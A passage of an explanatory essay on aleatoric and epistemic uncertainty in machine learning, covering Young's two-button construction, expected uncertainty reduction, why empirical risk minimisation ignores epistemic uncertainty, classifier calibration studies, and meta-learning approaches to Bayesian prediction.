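The same thing happens in machine learning when someone adds a feature, which is a measured property of each case. Suppose a sorting machine weighs fruit, and half of the 100-gram fruit it handles are lemons and half are limes. From weight alone, it can only guess which one a 100-gram fruit is, even after a million labelled examples, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the machine is then fitted with a colour sensor, and the two fruits never overlap in colour, the aleatoric uncertainty given both weight and colour is zero.

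The colour sensor doesn't help the machine immediately, because its million old examples contain no colours. The machine can now detect that a fruit is yellow, but it hasn't learned which fruit is yellow. If its model allows only one fruit per colour, it is in the same position as the English speaker with "kichwa", with one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. The sensor has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which one labelled yellow lemon removes. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates a similar transfer as seismologists adopt more sophisticated ways of predicting how strongly the ground will shake.

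Adding a sensor can be treated as changing the question, since "what is this 100-gram fruit?" and "what is this yellow 100-gram fruit?" have different inputs. This is a reasonable way to keep the definition, but it is harder to apply to a system that gathers its own inputs, such as the chatbot in the ICLR Blogposts essay, which can ask follow-up questions. If a user asks when the train leaves without naming a station, the text so far doesn't determine the answer, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for that text. But the chatbot can ask which station, which makes the uncertainty reducible and so epistemic. Its input is a string of text both before and after it asks, so the kind of input hasn't changed. For the engineering version of this puzzle, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen answer that the uncertainty stays epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and then becomes aleatoric.

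### A case where more of the same data never helps

In the fruit example, a new measurement removes an aleatoric uncertainty that more data do not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) presents the opposite case, in which the uncertainty is epistemic from the start but more training data do not reduce it.

Young's construction is like a box with two buttons. Each press of the left button displays 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The right button always displays the same digit, which the maker chose once by tossing a fair coin. The learner is given this description, but its training data come only from the left button. It must predict what the right button will display.

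Any particular record of *n* left presses has probability (1/2)ⁿ whether the hidden digit is 0 or 1. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the learner's beliefs in 0 and 1 by the same number, and after rescaling both are still one half. As with "kichwa", the prediction for the right button has 1 bit of entropy, all of it mutual information, so the uncertainty is wholly epistemic by the usual measure. Any number of further left presses would leave it at 1 bit, but a single press of the right button would reduce it to 0.

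More data can also fail to reduce uncertainty about what "kichwa" means. Someone could read English newspapers for fifty years without learning the meaning, which they could find by looking the word up in a Swahili dictionary.

Young derives two theorems from the construction. The non-partition theorem establishes that aleatoric uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty "reducible by more training data" do not cover every case between them, because the uncertainty about the right button is neither. The inconsistency theorem concerns two commitments that many researchers hold together:

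- epistemic uncertainty is the mutual-information term;
- epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

No classification can satisfy both commitments. The mutual-information term accounts for the whole bit, so by one commitment the bit is epistemic. More training data doesn't remove it, so by the other commitment it must be aleatoric, yet the aleatoric term is zero.

The proof takes three lines. Young credits earlier writers with the underlying idea that where an uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it are separate matters. The theorem adds a case so simple that the conflict cannot be due to a poor approximation or a badly trained network.

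### How special the case is

The construction conveniently assumes that the right button has no noise and that the training data contain no right presses. The first assumption turns out not to matter much. Suppose the right button displays the wrong digit 10% of the time. The learner's one bit of uncertainty then splits into 0.47 aleatoric bits and 0.53 epistemic bits. Left presses still leave the epistemic part unchanged. One right press reduces it to 0.21 bits on average, two reduce it to 0.12, and Young proves that it keeps shrinking with further right presses at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

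The theorem depends on the training data containing no right presses. As Young acknowledges, if the data include any fixed share of them, however small, the epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data accumulate and the usual definition holds again. The theorem therefore describes a boundary case, but it also matters for finite datasets, because the number of examples required grows in inverse proportion to the share. For a team with a fixed budget, very rare data are nearly as bad as none. With 10% noise and one right press in every 10,000 examples, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples. This is plausible because 46% of such datasets wouldn't contain a single right press.

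More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young gives an example that amounts to predicting the second of two covered fair coins, where the hidden quantity the predictor might learn about is the first coin. Seeing the first coin wouldn't help predict the second, so the mutual information between them is zero. Then a sensor reports that the coins match. The predictor still gives the second coin 50:50 odds, but seeing the first would now reveal the second, so the mutual information rises to 1 bit while the total uncertainty stays the same.

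A less contrived version uses two statistical models of a curve that agree wherever there are data and differ beyond that range. Observations inside the range cannot establish which model is right, but they make each model's predictions just outside it more precise, so the two predictions overlap less. In Young's simulations, the epistemic term at one point outside the range rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits as the number of observations grew from 2 to 32. The increase is tiny, but it appeared at every step, and the definition requires a decrease.

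This rise suggests a test. If the existing data source carries no information about which model is right, more data from it cannot reduce epistemic uncertainty, so a clear fall shows that the source is informative. The test gave the right answer in all twenty of Young's trial runs, ten on an uninformative source and ten on an informative one. It has two serious limits. A flat curve is inconclusive, because the uncertainty might be falling too slowly to notice, and the calculation requires someone to know the candidate models and their starting probabilities, as Young did in these simulations. Neither is known for an ordinary trained network. Young leaves that problem open, but proves that the disagreement in a deep ensemble is no substitute for the calculation.

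### Sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible uncertainty

Young proposes calling an uncertainty reducible only relative to an "acquisition class", a set of permitted ways to gather data. This divides total uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which keeps its usual meaning, and two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. Unlimited data from the existing source would remove sample-reducible uncertainty, while only data from a different source would remove mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

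| Prediction | Existing source | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | More tosses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown coin | More tosses | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Right button | Left presses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right button, 10% noise | Left presses | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

(All amounts are in bits.) Separating the two epistemic columns helps a team decide what data to collect, which it couldn't do from a single epistemic score. The team should collect more of the same data if its uncertainty is sample-reducible, and a different kind of data if it is mechanism-reducible.

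Three categories are still not quite enough. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday and put it back in a pocket without looking. The uncertainty about how it landed is epistemic, but no source of data can now recover the result. Young's formulas allow for this because they define the mechanism-reducible part relative to a particular richer set of sources. Any uncertainty those sources can't remove is left over, but the scheme has no name for it.

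Defenders of the usual definition can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. The right button then poses no problem, since one press removes the uncertainty. Young answers that this reply gives up the definition as it is usually written and accepts that reducibility depends on the data source. If the defender allows every possible source, "reducible" just means having positive mutual information, and the definition adds nothing.

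Young also argues that what researchers say they mean matters less than what they build. Some test a new estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it falls as the training set grows, and at least one popular method includes this decrease in its formula. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. All three practices assume that more of the same data will reduce epistemic uncertainty.

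This answer is convincing about the tests and the formula, because an estimator that correctly reported 1 bit for the right button at every size of training set would fail a test that requires the estimate to decline. It is less convincing about data collection in general. In active learning, the algorithm often picks from a pool of unlabelled inputs. If the pool contains a right press, an algorithm that uses mutual information will choose it immediately, since its label provides 1 bit of information and the label of a left press provides none. In this example, the measure is a good guide to what to collect, unless nobody has put the right button in the pool.

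### Uncertainty reduction as a property of a plan

Bickford-Smith and colleagues had already proposed a more thorough replacement the year before. They drop the idea that uncertainty comes in two kinds with fixed sizes, and ask how much a learner's uncertainty would fall if it carried out a given plan. The answer requires three ingredients: a loss, which determines how to measure uncertainty; a learning method, which turns data into predictions; and a policy for gathering data. With these in place,

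expected uncertainty reduction = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the new data

where the average runs over all the data that the policy might produce. Letting the amount of new data grow without limit gives a reducible and an irreducible part. For the box with two buttons, the reduction is 0 bits under the policy "press left for ever" and 1 bit under "press right once".

The barometer town shows how reducible uncertainty depends on the learning method. When the needle is at low, the town's learner gives a 55% chance of rain. Its uncertainty under squared error is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, which is the loss it would expect if its forecast were right (the true expected loss is 0.2225). If the town keeps its log forever, the forecast approaches 65% under the programmer's restrictive rules, and the uncertainty falls to 0.2275, a reduction of 0.02. A second learner also starts at 55% but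 can give low and middling separate forecasts. With the same log, its forecast approaches the true 80% and its uncertainty falls to 0.16, a reduction of 0.0875. The weather, instrument and log are the same for both learners, but the second has more than four times as much reducible uncertainty.

The reduction can also be negative, because a learner can properly become less certain as it learns. When the needle is at middling, the second learner moves from 55% to the true 50%, so its uncertainty rises from 0.2475 to 0.25.

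The choice of policy stops mattering in the long run only under strict conditions. In the case Bickford-Smith and colleagues describe, the learner must update exactly by Bayes' rule, its model must be correct, and the policy must sample densely across all possible inputs. A policy that never presses the right button violates the last condition, so Young's construction is an example of the dependence on policy that they had already identified.

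They also object that having only two categories leads writers to use the same name for different quantities. Writers use "aleatoric" for both the noise in the training data and the uncertainty that a learner would have after unlimited data. These differ when the task is to estimate a coin's bias, because the uncertainty about the bias goes to zero even though the tosses stay noisy. Similarly, "epistemic" can refer to uncertainty about a model's parameters or to the reducible uncertainty in its predictions. If a model's forecast is the product of two parameters, the data may determine the product exactly but leave both parameters unknown.

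Expected uncertainty reduction is well defined, but a learner can only estimate it, because nobody has unlimited data or knows in advance what new data will look like. In practice, the learner simulates new data from its current beliefs. Suppose it is 99% sure that the right button displays a fresh random digit at each press, and assigns 1% probability to the digit never changing. It will estimate that endless right presses would reduce its uncertainty by 0.01 bits. If the digit never changes, they would reduce it by the full bit. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the learner's current beliefs. For this reason, Bickford-Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of modest, realistic amounts of new data and focusing less on the limit of infinite data.

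### Conflicting definitions, and a proposal to drop both words

The nine schools of thought in the ICLR Blogposts essay, which include both sides of the dispute over mutual information, disagree even about cases this simple. One school measures the conflict between hypotheses, which is the highest possible for the right button. Another counts the hypotheses that remain plausible, and that count is close to the minimum because only two remain. A third measures how far the input is from the training data. Its uncertainty is high for the right button because no training example came from there, but it would be just as high if the learner already knew the hidden digit.

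Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. One school defines it as the loss of the best hypothesis in the chosen hypothesis space, given unlimited data, and another as the variance of the outcome for a given input. On a low morning in the barometer town, these are 0.1825 and 0.16. The difference of 0.0225 is the extra loss caused by the programmer's rules, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman count as epistemic. The first school counts it as aleatoric because observing more mornings won't remove it. Another school defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever is left after subtracting the aleatoric part, so this disagreement affects its definition too.

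Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which they find useful for saying roughly what an uncertainty estimate is for. They ask writers to follow the words with an exact definition, and to think about the causes of uncertainty in a system or the task the estimate must serve.

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* (ICML 2026) questions the aleatoric and epistemic categories and offers an alternative based on betting. It treats a probability as a price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The forecaster is internally coherent if no set of bets at those prices is certain to lose the forecaster money, and externally coherent if a "Sceptic" with limited information cannot exploit the prices as outcomes come in. On this view, reliability is always relative to the hypothesis class, the Sceptic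 and the data that actually occurred.

Verma's *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* develops the same approach at greater length, using a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day. If it rains on half of all days, a Sceptic who knows nothing else cannot make a steady profit. But suppose it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. A Sceptic who knows the season, which is the added feature here, can buy rain tickets at 0.50 in summer and sell them at the same price in winter, gaining 0.30 per ticket on average. Verma concludes that all uncertainty in practical machine learning is a lack of knowledge, which the right further knowledge would reduce, so calling only some of it reducible is confusing.

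Verma also argues that no agent can measure its own epistemic uncertainty as a distance from the truth, because measuring the distance requires knowing the truth, and an agent that knew the truth would state it. But an agent can estimate the distance without knowing the truth. A pollster who doesn't know the election result can still calculate a margin of error, and after five heads and five tails the predictor with the unknown coin can calculate that its squared distance from the true bias is 1/52 on average. Such calculations are not contradictory, but they rest on assumptions that may be false, which is a good reason to have an outsider test the forecasts.

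The betting account handles hard cases well. A Sceptic who films the launch can beat a forecaster who gives every toss a probability of 0.50, and so can a Sceptic who has pressed the right button once. It's less clear that the account makes the old distinction unnecessary. A forecaster who wants to improve must still find out what a successful Sceptic would know and whether that knowledge can be obtained, which it usually can't for a coin already in the air. Someone deciding where to spend money on data needs terms that distinguish obtainable knowledge from the rest.

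### What defenders of the distinction can keep

None of these arguments refutes a definition of epistemic uncertainty based on lack of knowledge. The learner doesn't know the hidden digit, so its uncertainty about the right button is epistemic, whatever data it is receiving. Defenders do have to give up the inference from "epistemic" to "more training data will help", and the idea that an outcome has one true amount of aleatoric uncertainty for every observer. They can still say that a hospital's model has little left to learn from scans of the kind it already uses, as long as they specify the scans, the model and the source of new cases.

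Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, keep both categories and ask analysts to state their assumptions clearly. Their example is the wind load on a building. The wind is aleatory, but engineers model it from historical records, so the uncertainty in their model is epistemic and shrinks as the records grow. Under the earthquake hazard guidance that the National Academies reviewed, analysts must likewise treat the two kinds separately and show users the epistemic part in full.

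The distinction is also useful when uncertainty can't be reduced because, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out, epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose a roof rests on two supports and collapses only if both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of collapse is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose the 1% reflects doubt about the batch of steel that both supports came from. There is a 10% chance that the batch is bad, in which case each support independently has a 10% chance of failing, and supports from a good batch never fail. Each support still has a 1% chance of failing overall, but the chance of collapse is now 10% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. An engineer who treats the failures as independent will therefore underestimate the chance of collapse tenfold, even if nobody can ever test the batch.

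## Why standard training leaves epistemic uncertainty out

The engineer who is unsure about the steel gets the right answer by including both a good batch and a bad batch in the calculation. Standard machine-learning training keeps only one hypothesis, so the finished model's predictions don't account for the possibility that a different hypothesis is correct.

### What training minimises

The risk of a hypothesis *h* is its expected loss over all the cases it could meet,

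R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

where X is a random input, Y is its label and L is the loss. Nobody can calculate this without the true distribution of inputs and labels, so empirical risk minimisation replaces it with the average over the *m* training examples, the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The justification is a law of large numbers. As Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains, the empirical risk converges to the true risk for all hypotheses at once as *m* grows. (This requires a hypothesis space that isn't too complex.)

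When a model outputs probabilities, developers usually train it with logarithmic loss. Suppose the same input appears *n* times in the training data, with *k* heads, and the model gives heads a probability of *q*. Its average loss on those examples is

−(k/n) log₂ q − ((n − k)/n) log₂ (1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives k/q = (n − k)/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest when the prediction q equals the observed frequency, k/n.

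This example has three inputs and a model flexible enough to treat each one separately. The standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n), estimates how far the observed frequency typically falls from the true chance.

| Input | Times seen | Heads | Prediction after training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | about 0.35 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | about 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0 | anything | none |

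The predictions for A and B are identical, but the evidence behind them is very different. B's true chance of heads is almost certainly between 47% and 53%. A's could easily be 20%, since a coin with that chance of heads gives exactly one head in two tosses 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

C contributes no term to the sum, so every prediction for C gives the same training loss. The model's output for C therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is how its design and training procedure lead it to generalize to unseen inputs. If C resembles an input that always landed heads, the model may well give heads a probability of 99%.

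The training data do contain the difference between A and B. Moving A's prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 makes its two tosses only 4% less probable, while the same move for B makes its 2,000 tosses less probable by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷. The total loss is therefore nearly flat around the best prediction for A and very steep around the best prediction for B. Training searches for the lowest point and returns only its location. (Some approximate Bayesian methods go back and measure the steepness.)

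### Varshney and Alemzadeh's critique

The most direct criticism of this way of training is in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), which argues that safety requires reducing epistemic uncertainty as well as risk, and that empirical risk minimisation deals only with risk. The argument has four premises, which are not equally strong and do not all concern epistemic uncertainty.

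**The training data may come from the wrong distribution.** The convergence result assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. If engineers don't know which distribution their examples came from, they can't apply the standard corrections for a known mismatch. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered this problem in an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. Some of the most predictive features reflected contracts that required people to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. A model that used this pattern would have had a low empirical risk but failed once the contracts ran out.

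**Rare cases may be missing.** Even a sample from the right distribution can have no examples in large regions of the input space. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion and resembles nobody else in the data. Any prediction for this person depends almost entirely on inductive bias, as does the prediction for input C.

**Guarantees about averages are of little use for judging single cases.** A model with a true error rate of 5% will make one mistake on average in a clinic with 20 patients, but there is a 26% chance that it will make two or more. Over a million patients, the observed rate would be very close to 5%. Varshney and Alemzadeh count this small-sample variation as a further uncertainty that matters for safety. It is aleatoric, though, because it would remain even if the clinic knew the error rate exactly. More importantly,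 averages don't show which patients the errors affect. A test that is right for 99% of patients could be no better than a coin toss for the 2% with unusual anatomy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, which she can't learn from the average.

**The usual loss measures error, not harm.** It compares the predicted label with the actual one and ignores everything else about the case. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, Varshney and Alemzadeh found that using the applicant's surname improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points. But surnames there are a strong indicator of religion and caste, and the resulting decisions were less fair. This is a good objection to the loss, but it has little to do with epistemic uncertainty. Minimising even a perfect measure of harm would still return one hypothesis and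 no record of how well the data supported it.

The premises about mismatched data and missing cases support the claim that standard training leaves out epistemic uncertainty, while those about averages and harm explain why the omission can be dangerous.

The premise about mismatched data also applies to Bayesian learning, so it doesn't single out empirical risk minimisation. A Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed coin will go wrong if somebody swaps the coin, and its posterior may be narrow when that happens. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that if something completely unpredictable can happen, there is hardly any way to reduce predictive uncertainty. Regions without training data are the clearer case against empirical risk minimisation in particular, because a posterior would at least remain wide there.

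### Why regularisation does not repair it

Machine-learning researchers have long known that minimising empirical risk works badly when examples are scarce. The standard remedy is structural risk minimisation, which restricts the complexity of the hypothesis space or penalises complex hypotheses, which is known as regularisation. Varshney accepts that this helps with small samples, but finds that it still leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

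A simple penalty for the coins shows why. Suppose we add −log₂ q − log₂ (1 − q) to the total loss for each input, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the data. An input that landed heads three times out of three now gets a prediction of 4/5 instead of 100%. But an input that landed heads 4,000 times out of 5,000 gets 4,001/5,002, which is also about 80%. The penalty improves the prediction for the input with little data, but makes it almost identical to the prediction for the input with a lot of data. It also determines the prediction for C, setting it to 0.5, which A and B already had.

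In Bayesian terms, this penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior (the learner's starting distribution over hypotheses), so minimising the penalised loss selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. For A, B and C, the three posteriors all peak at 0.5, but their standard deviations are about 0.19, 0.01 and 0.22, and keeping only the peak discards this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about choosing the most probable hypothesis in general, and add that people often settle for it because averaging over all the hypotheses is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

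Regularisation reduces the errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't identify which predictions to distrust. A hospital needs that information when deciding whether to refer a patient. A more ambitious approach is to change the loss itself so that reporting epistemic uncertainty improves a model's score, but this has its own problems.

### The practical obstacles

A learner can in principle keep its posterior, as in the barometer town example, which took only two hypotheses and some arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that exact Bayesian inference is intractable in large networks, and tests a range of approximations. Bayes' rule requires rescaling by a sum over every hypothesis. ResNet-18, one of the smaller image classifiers used in the paper, has 11.7 million parameters. If each parameter could take only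 two values, the number of possible networks would have about 3.5 million digits.

Sampling methods avoid listing all the possibilities, but they still take a lot of computation. In one set of experiments with ResNet-18, Rosso and colleagues sampled only the parameters of the first one or two layers and kept the rest fixed. Their deep ensembles avoid Bayesian calculations by training five or ten networks separately, which takes five or ten times as much computation as training one. That may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but much less so for a model that already uses all the hardware its developer can afford.

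A more basic difficulty is the lack of labels. A training example records an input and an outcome, but not the true probability of that outcome or how far the model's prediction was from it. Training that lowers the expected log loss also lowers the average epistemic error, which is the extra loss from predicting the wrong probability (for log loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). But the developer sees only the sum of this error and the entropy of the outcome. A loss of 0.74 bits could be 0.72 bits of entropy and 0.02 bits of epistemic error, or 0.60 and 0.14, which would call for different decisions about collecting more data.

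Researchers can separate the two parts if they know the true probabilities. Nobody knows these for ordinary photographs or patients, so in practice researchers have to build an artificial problem. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) did this for image classifiers by comparing their predictions with exact probabilities from an oracle. The epistemic part kept falling as a power of the number of training examples, but the standard metrics hid this improvement because they mixed it with the noise. On a harder problem with 1,000 classes, the epistemic part stalled between about 2,000 and 10,000 examples and then started to fall again. A team that saw its progress stall there might have concluded that only noise was left.

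Finally, developers have little incentive to solve a problem that their tests barely detect. Suppose the true chance of heads for input A is 50% and a model wrongly gives it 90%. That mistake would raise the average log loss by only about 0.0007 bits on test data with the same mix of inputs as the training data, because one input in a thousand is an A. Input C would not appear at all. Tests that score accuracy are even less sensitive, and those that give no credit for declining to answer reward guessing. Gray (2024), in the essay *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, complains that epistemic uncertainty is "often ignored or assumed away" in training, leaving a single middle-of-the-road model. Gray doesn't count how often this happens, but the way developers train and test their models gives the judgement some support.

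### Confident errors in older and newer models

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the result with two mistakes by EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019. It wrongly labelled one test photograph "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83.14% and another "stone wall" with 87.63%. Two mistakes are weak evidence of overconfidence, although these have become stock examples of it. A model whose probabilities exactly match how often it is right will still be wrong on about one in six of its 83% predictions and one in eight of its 88% predictions.

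A fairer test is calibration, which is whether a model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Early studies found that the networks of the time were systematically overconfident. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were right more often than their confidence implied on familiar kinds of photograph. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 9.4 percentage points, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 3.8 points. Here higher accuracy came with worse calibration, as one might expect if developers compete mainly on accuracy.

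EfficientNet's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how newer models behave on familiar images. Unfamiliar images are a better test of whether training leaves out epistemic uncertainty. Hekler and colleagues tested models on images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five strengths, and on two new collections of real photographs. On the milder of the two collections, calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones.

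Hekler and colleagues found that unfamiliar images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in old and new models alike, though by less in the new ones. The newer models started out underconfident, so this change brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. If they had properly tracked their epistemic uncertainty, their confidence would have fallen as fast as their accuracy. On this evidence, much of the improvement came from two errors cancelling out rather than from a learned ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

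The effects of recalibration support this explanation. Temperature scaling uses a single number, chosen on familiar data, to sharpen or soften all of a model's predictions. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images from 9.4 to 1.6 points. But at the two strongest levels of corruption, it increased EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 points, because it corrected the underconfidence that had been offsetting the model's overconfidence on corrupted images. The pattern may not extend to medicine. On four biomedical datasets, architecture mattered more than model generation, and convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers.

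*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a similar split. Classifiers trained on one dataset typically become somewhat overconfident when the data change, whereas CLIP and SigLIP, general-purpose models that score how well an image matches a written label, spread their probabilities almost evenly over the labels. The paper corrects for this by choosing a temperature that brings the general model's predictions into line with those of the specialised one. If one number chosen after training can change a model's confidence this much, raw confidence is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

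Even perfect calibration would not provide a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knows no Swahili can be perfectly calibrated on a thousand yes-or-no questions about Swahili vocabulary by answering "50%" to each, if half of them have the answer "yes".

### Whether enough data makes the omission harmless

Varshney and Alemzadeh concede that some applications, with huge training and test sets and the freedom to experiment, have little epistemic uncertainty. A web portal choosing its top news story can train on billions of examples, test alternatives on its readers and measure success by average clicks. Varshney thinks such a portal can concentrate on minimising risk. Medical diagnosis, lending and sentencing usually lack these advantages, and their mistakes are much more serious.

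The concession is sensible, but whether it holds depends on which inputs the extra data cover. If the training set in the coin example grows a thousandfold with the same mix of inputs, A will have 2,000 tosses and a standard error of about 0.01, which solves its problem, but C will still have no tosses. Kendall and Gal similarly found in their vision experiments that larger training sets reduced epistemic uncertainty, but that it rose considerably when they tested the models on data from a different source. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty did not rise, so a system that reported only aleatoric uncertainty would have given no warning of the change.

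Rosso and colleagues tested the claim about scale directly. In simple statistical models, epistemic variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of examples, but large networks do not satisfy the assumptions behind that result. The researchers trained image classifiers on growing shares of standard datasets, and a small language model on growing shares of a set of modular-arithmetic problems, and estimated epistemic uncertainty in several ways. It usually fell as a power of *N*, but the power varied with the architecture, the optimiser and other choices. If uncertainty falls as 1/√*N* rather than 1/*N*, a hundred times as much data reduces it tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Rosso and colleagues conclude that "so much data" is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

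This conclusion goes further than the experiments support. They measured disagreement among several networks, or among runs of one network with parts of it switched off at random, which may differ from the networks' actual epistemic uncertainty. In one combination of methods, the measure rose as the training data grew. When the researchers fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model already trained on a massive amount of text, the measure stayed flat however many new examples they used. They suspect that the earlier training had saturated the measure, which could mean that little uncertainty was left or that the method could no longer detect it. Whether uncertainty is "negligible" also depends on the decision, since one percentage point may be vital to a nuclear regulator even if it is unimportant to a news portal.

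A large dataset can still contain little data on some groups of people. Gray discusses lenders whose cautious algorithms turn down applicants from minority groups for this reason. Suppose two groups have both repaid 90% of their past loans, but one has 10,000 past borrowers and the other has 50. If the lender approves a group only when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above 85%, it approves the larger group, whose lower end is 89.4%, and refuses the smaller one, whose lower end is 81.7%. Plain empirical risk minimisation would have given both groups 90% and treated them alike. The harm here comes from including epistemic uncertainty but then combining it with the estimate in a single score. An algorithm that could report "not enough information" would allow the lender to ask for more documents, which is better for the applicant than a refusal.

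### Whether training on many tasks brings it back

One dataset yields only observed frequencies, but a more interesting defence of standard training relies on many datasets, each treated as a single example. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin tosses. Each sequence came from a new coin, with a bias drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. The networks learned to predict each toss from the earlier ones by minimising the usual log loss.

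Predicting the observed frequency still minimises log loss, but that frequency is now measured across coins. Among sequences that begin with three heads, the fourth toss lands heads 80% of the time, so the network should learn to predict the same 80% that a Bayesian gets by averaging. More generally, the ideal prediction is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), known as Laplace's rule. The network can learn this rule without anyone calculating a posterior.

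*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this holds for any collection of tasks. If training draws tasks at random from the collection, the training sequences follow the same mixture of hypotheses that a Bayesian would use for prediction, and the expected log loss is lowest when the network's predictions match that mixture. A predictor's excess loss is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture, which is zero only if the two are identical.

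The theorem describes the ideal predictor. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a real network can reach this ideal only if some setting of its parameters represents the Bayesian solution and training finds that setting. Both seem achievable on small problems. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) with the exact Bayesian answer on statistical problems simple enough for that answer to be calculated, and found the two very close.

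The approach has also produced useful tools. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which train on many simulated datasets. A trained network can then take a whole new dataset as input and predict missing labels immediately. This moves the computation for Bayesian averaging into a single long training run, and the paper reports that the networks are orders of magnitude faster than standard methods for approximating a posterior. The best-known example is TabPFN, which is designed for data in tables. According to *Position* (2025), which argues that these networks will take over most Bayesian prediction, TabPFN got better results in 5 seconds than rival methods did after 4 hours of tuning, on tables of up to 10,000 examples.

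Training with log loss can therefore produce predictions that allow for ignorance, though it is less certain that this happens in large language models. Genewein and colleagues think that these models train implicitly on a rich mixture of tasks, and expect them to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs may keep them from reaching it. The averaging also covers only the tasks in the training. Genewein and colleagues trained a network on coins whose biases were evenly distributed, and none of the prompts they tried made it predict optimally for a coin known to land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. A prompt works like extra tosses, which narrow the network's predictions towards one bias and so cannot preserve two separate ones.

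Even a perfect Bayesian average is a single probability. Laplace's rule gives 0.5 for A, B and C. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) makes this point about prior-data fitted networks, whose output mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty so that nobody can separate the two from the output alone.

We can recover the difference by checking how each prediction would change with more data. A single imaginary head raises the prediction for C from 1/2 to 2/3, but raises the prediction for B by only about 0.0002. The martingale posterior method draws an imaginary outcome from the model's own prediction, adds it to the data, predicts again, and repeats these steps many times. Each run of this procedure gives a different long-run frequency of heads. Across runs, the frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for C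 and stay very close to one half for B. This spread shows how uncertain the model is about the chance of heads. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) suggests that choosing a good predictive model for this purpose may be easier in practice than choosing a prior, now that powerful general-purpose models are available.

Nagler and Rügamer identify two obstacles. The amount of computation grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of imaginary outcomes, because a transformer has to reread the growing dataset at every step. The method also requires the current prediction to equal the average of the possible next predictions, as it does for C, where 2/3 and 1/3 average to 1/2. They cite tests in which modern transformers substantially violated this requirement.

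Their own solution uses the network only for the first prediction and generates the later ones with a formula. This takes seconds, and they report well-calibrated intervals. But the formula's step sizes depend on the size of the whole training set and the number of features, not on how many training examples lie near the input. Two inputs with the same first prediction therefore get the same spread, even if the network was trained on thousands of examples similar to one and hardly any similar to the other.

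## Whether a training loss can reward a model for reporting its ignorance

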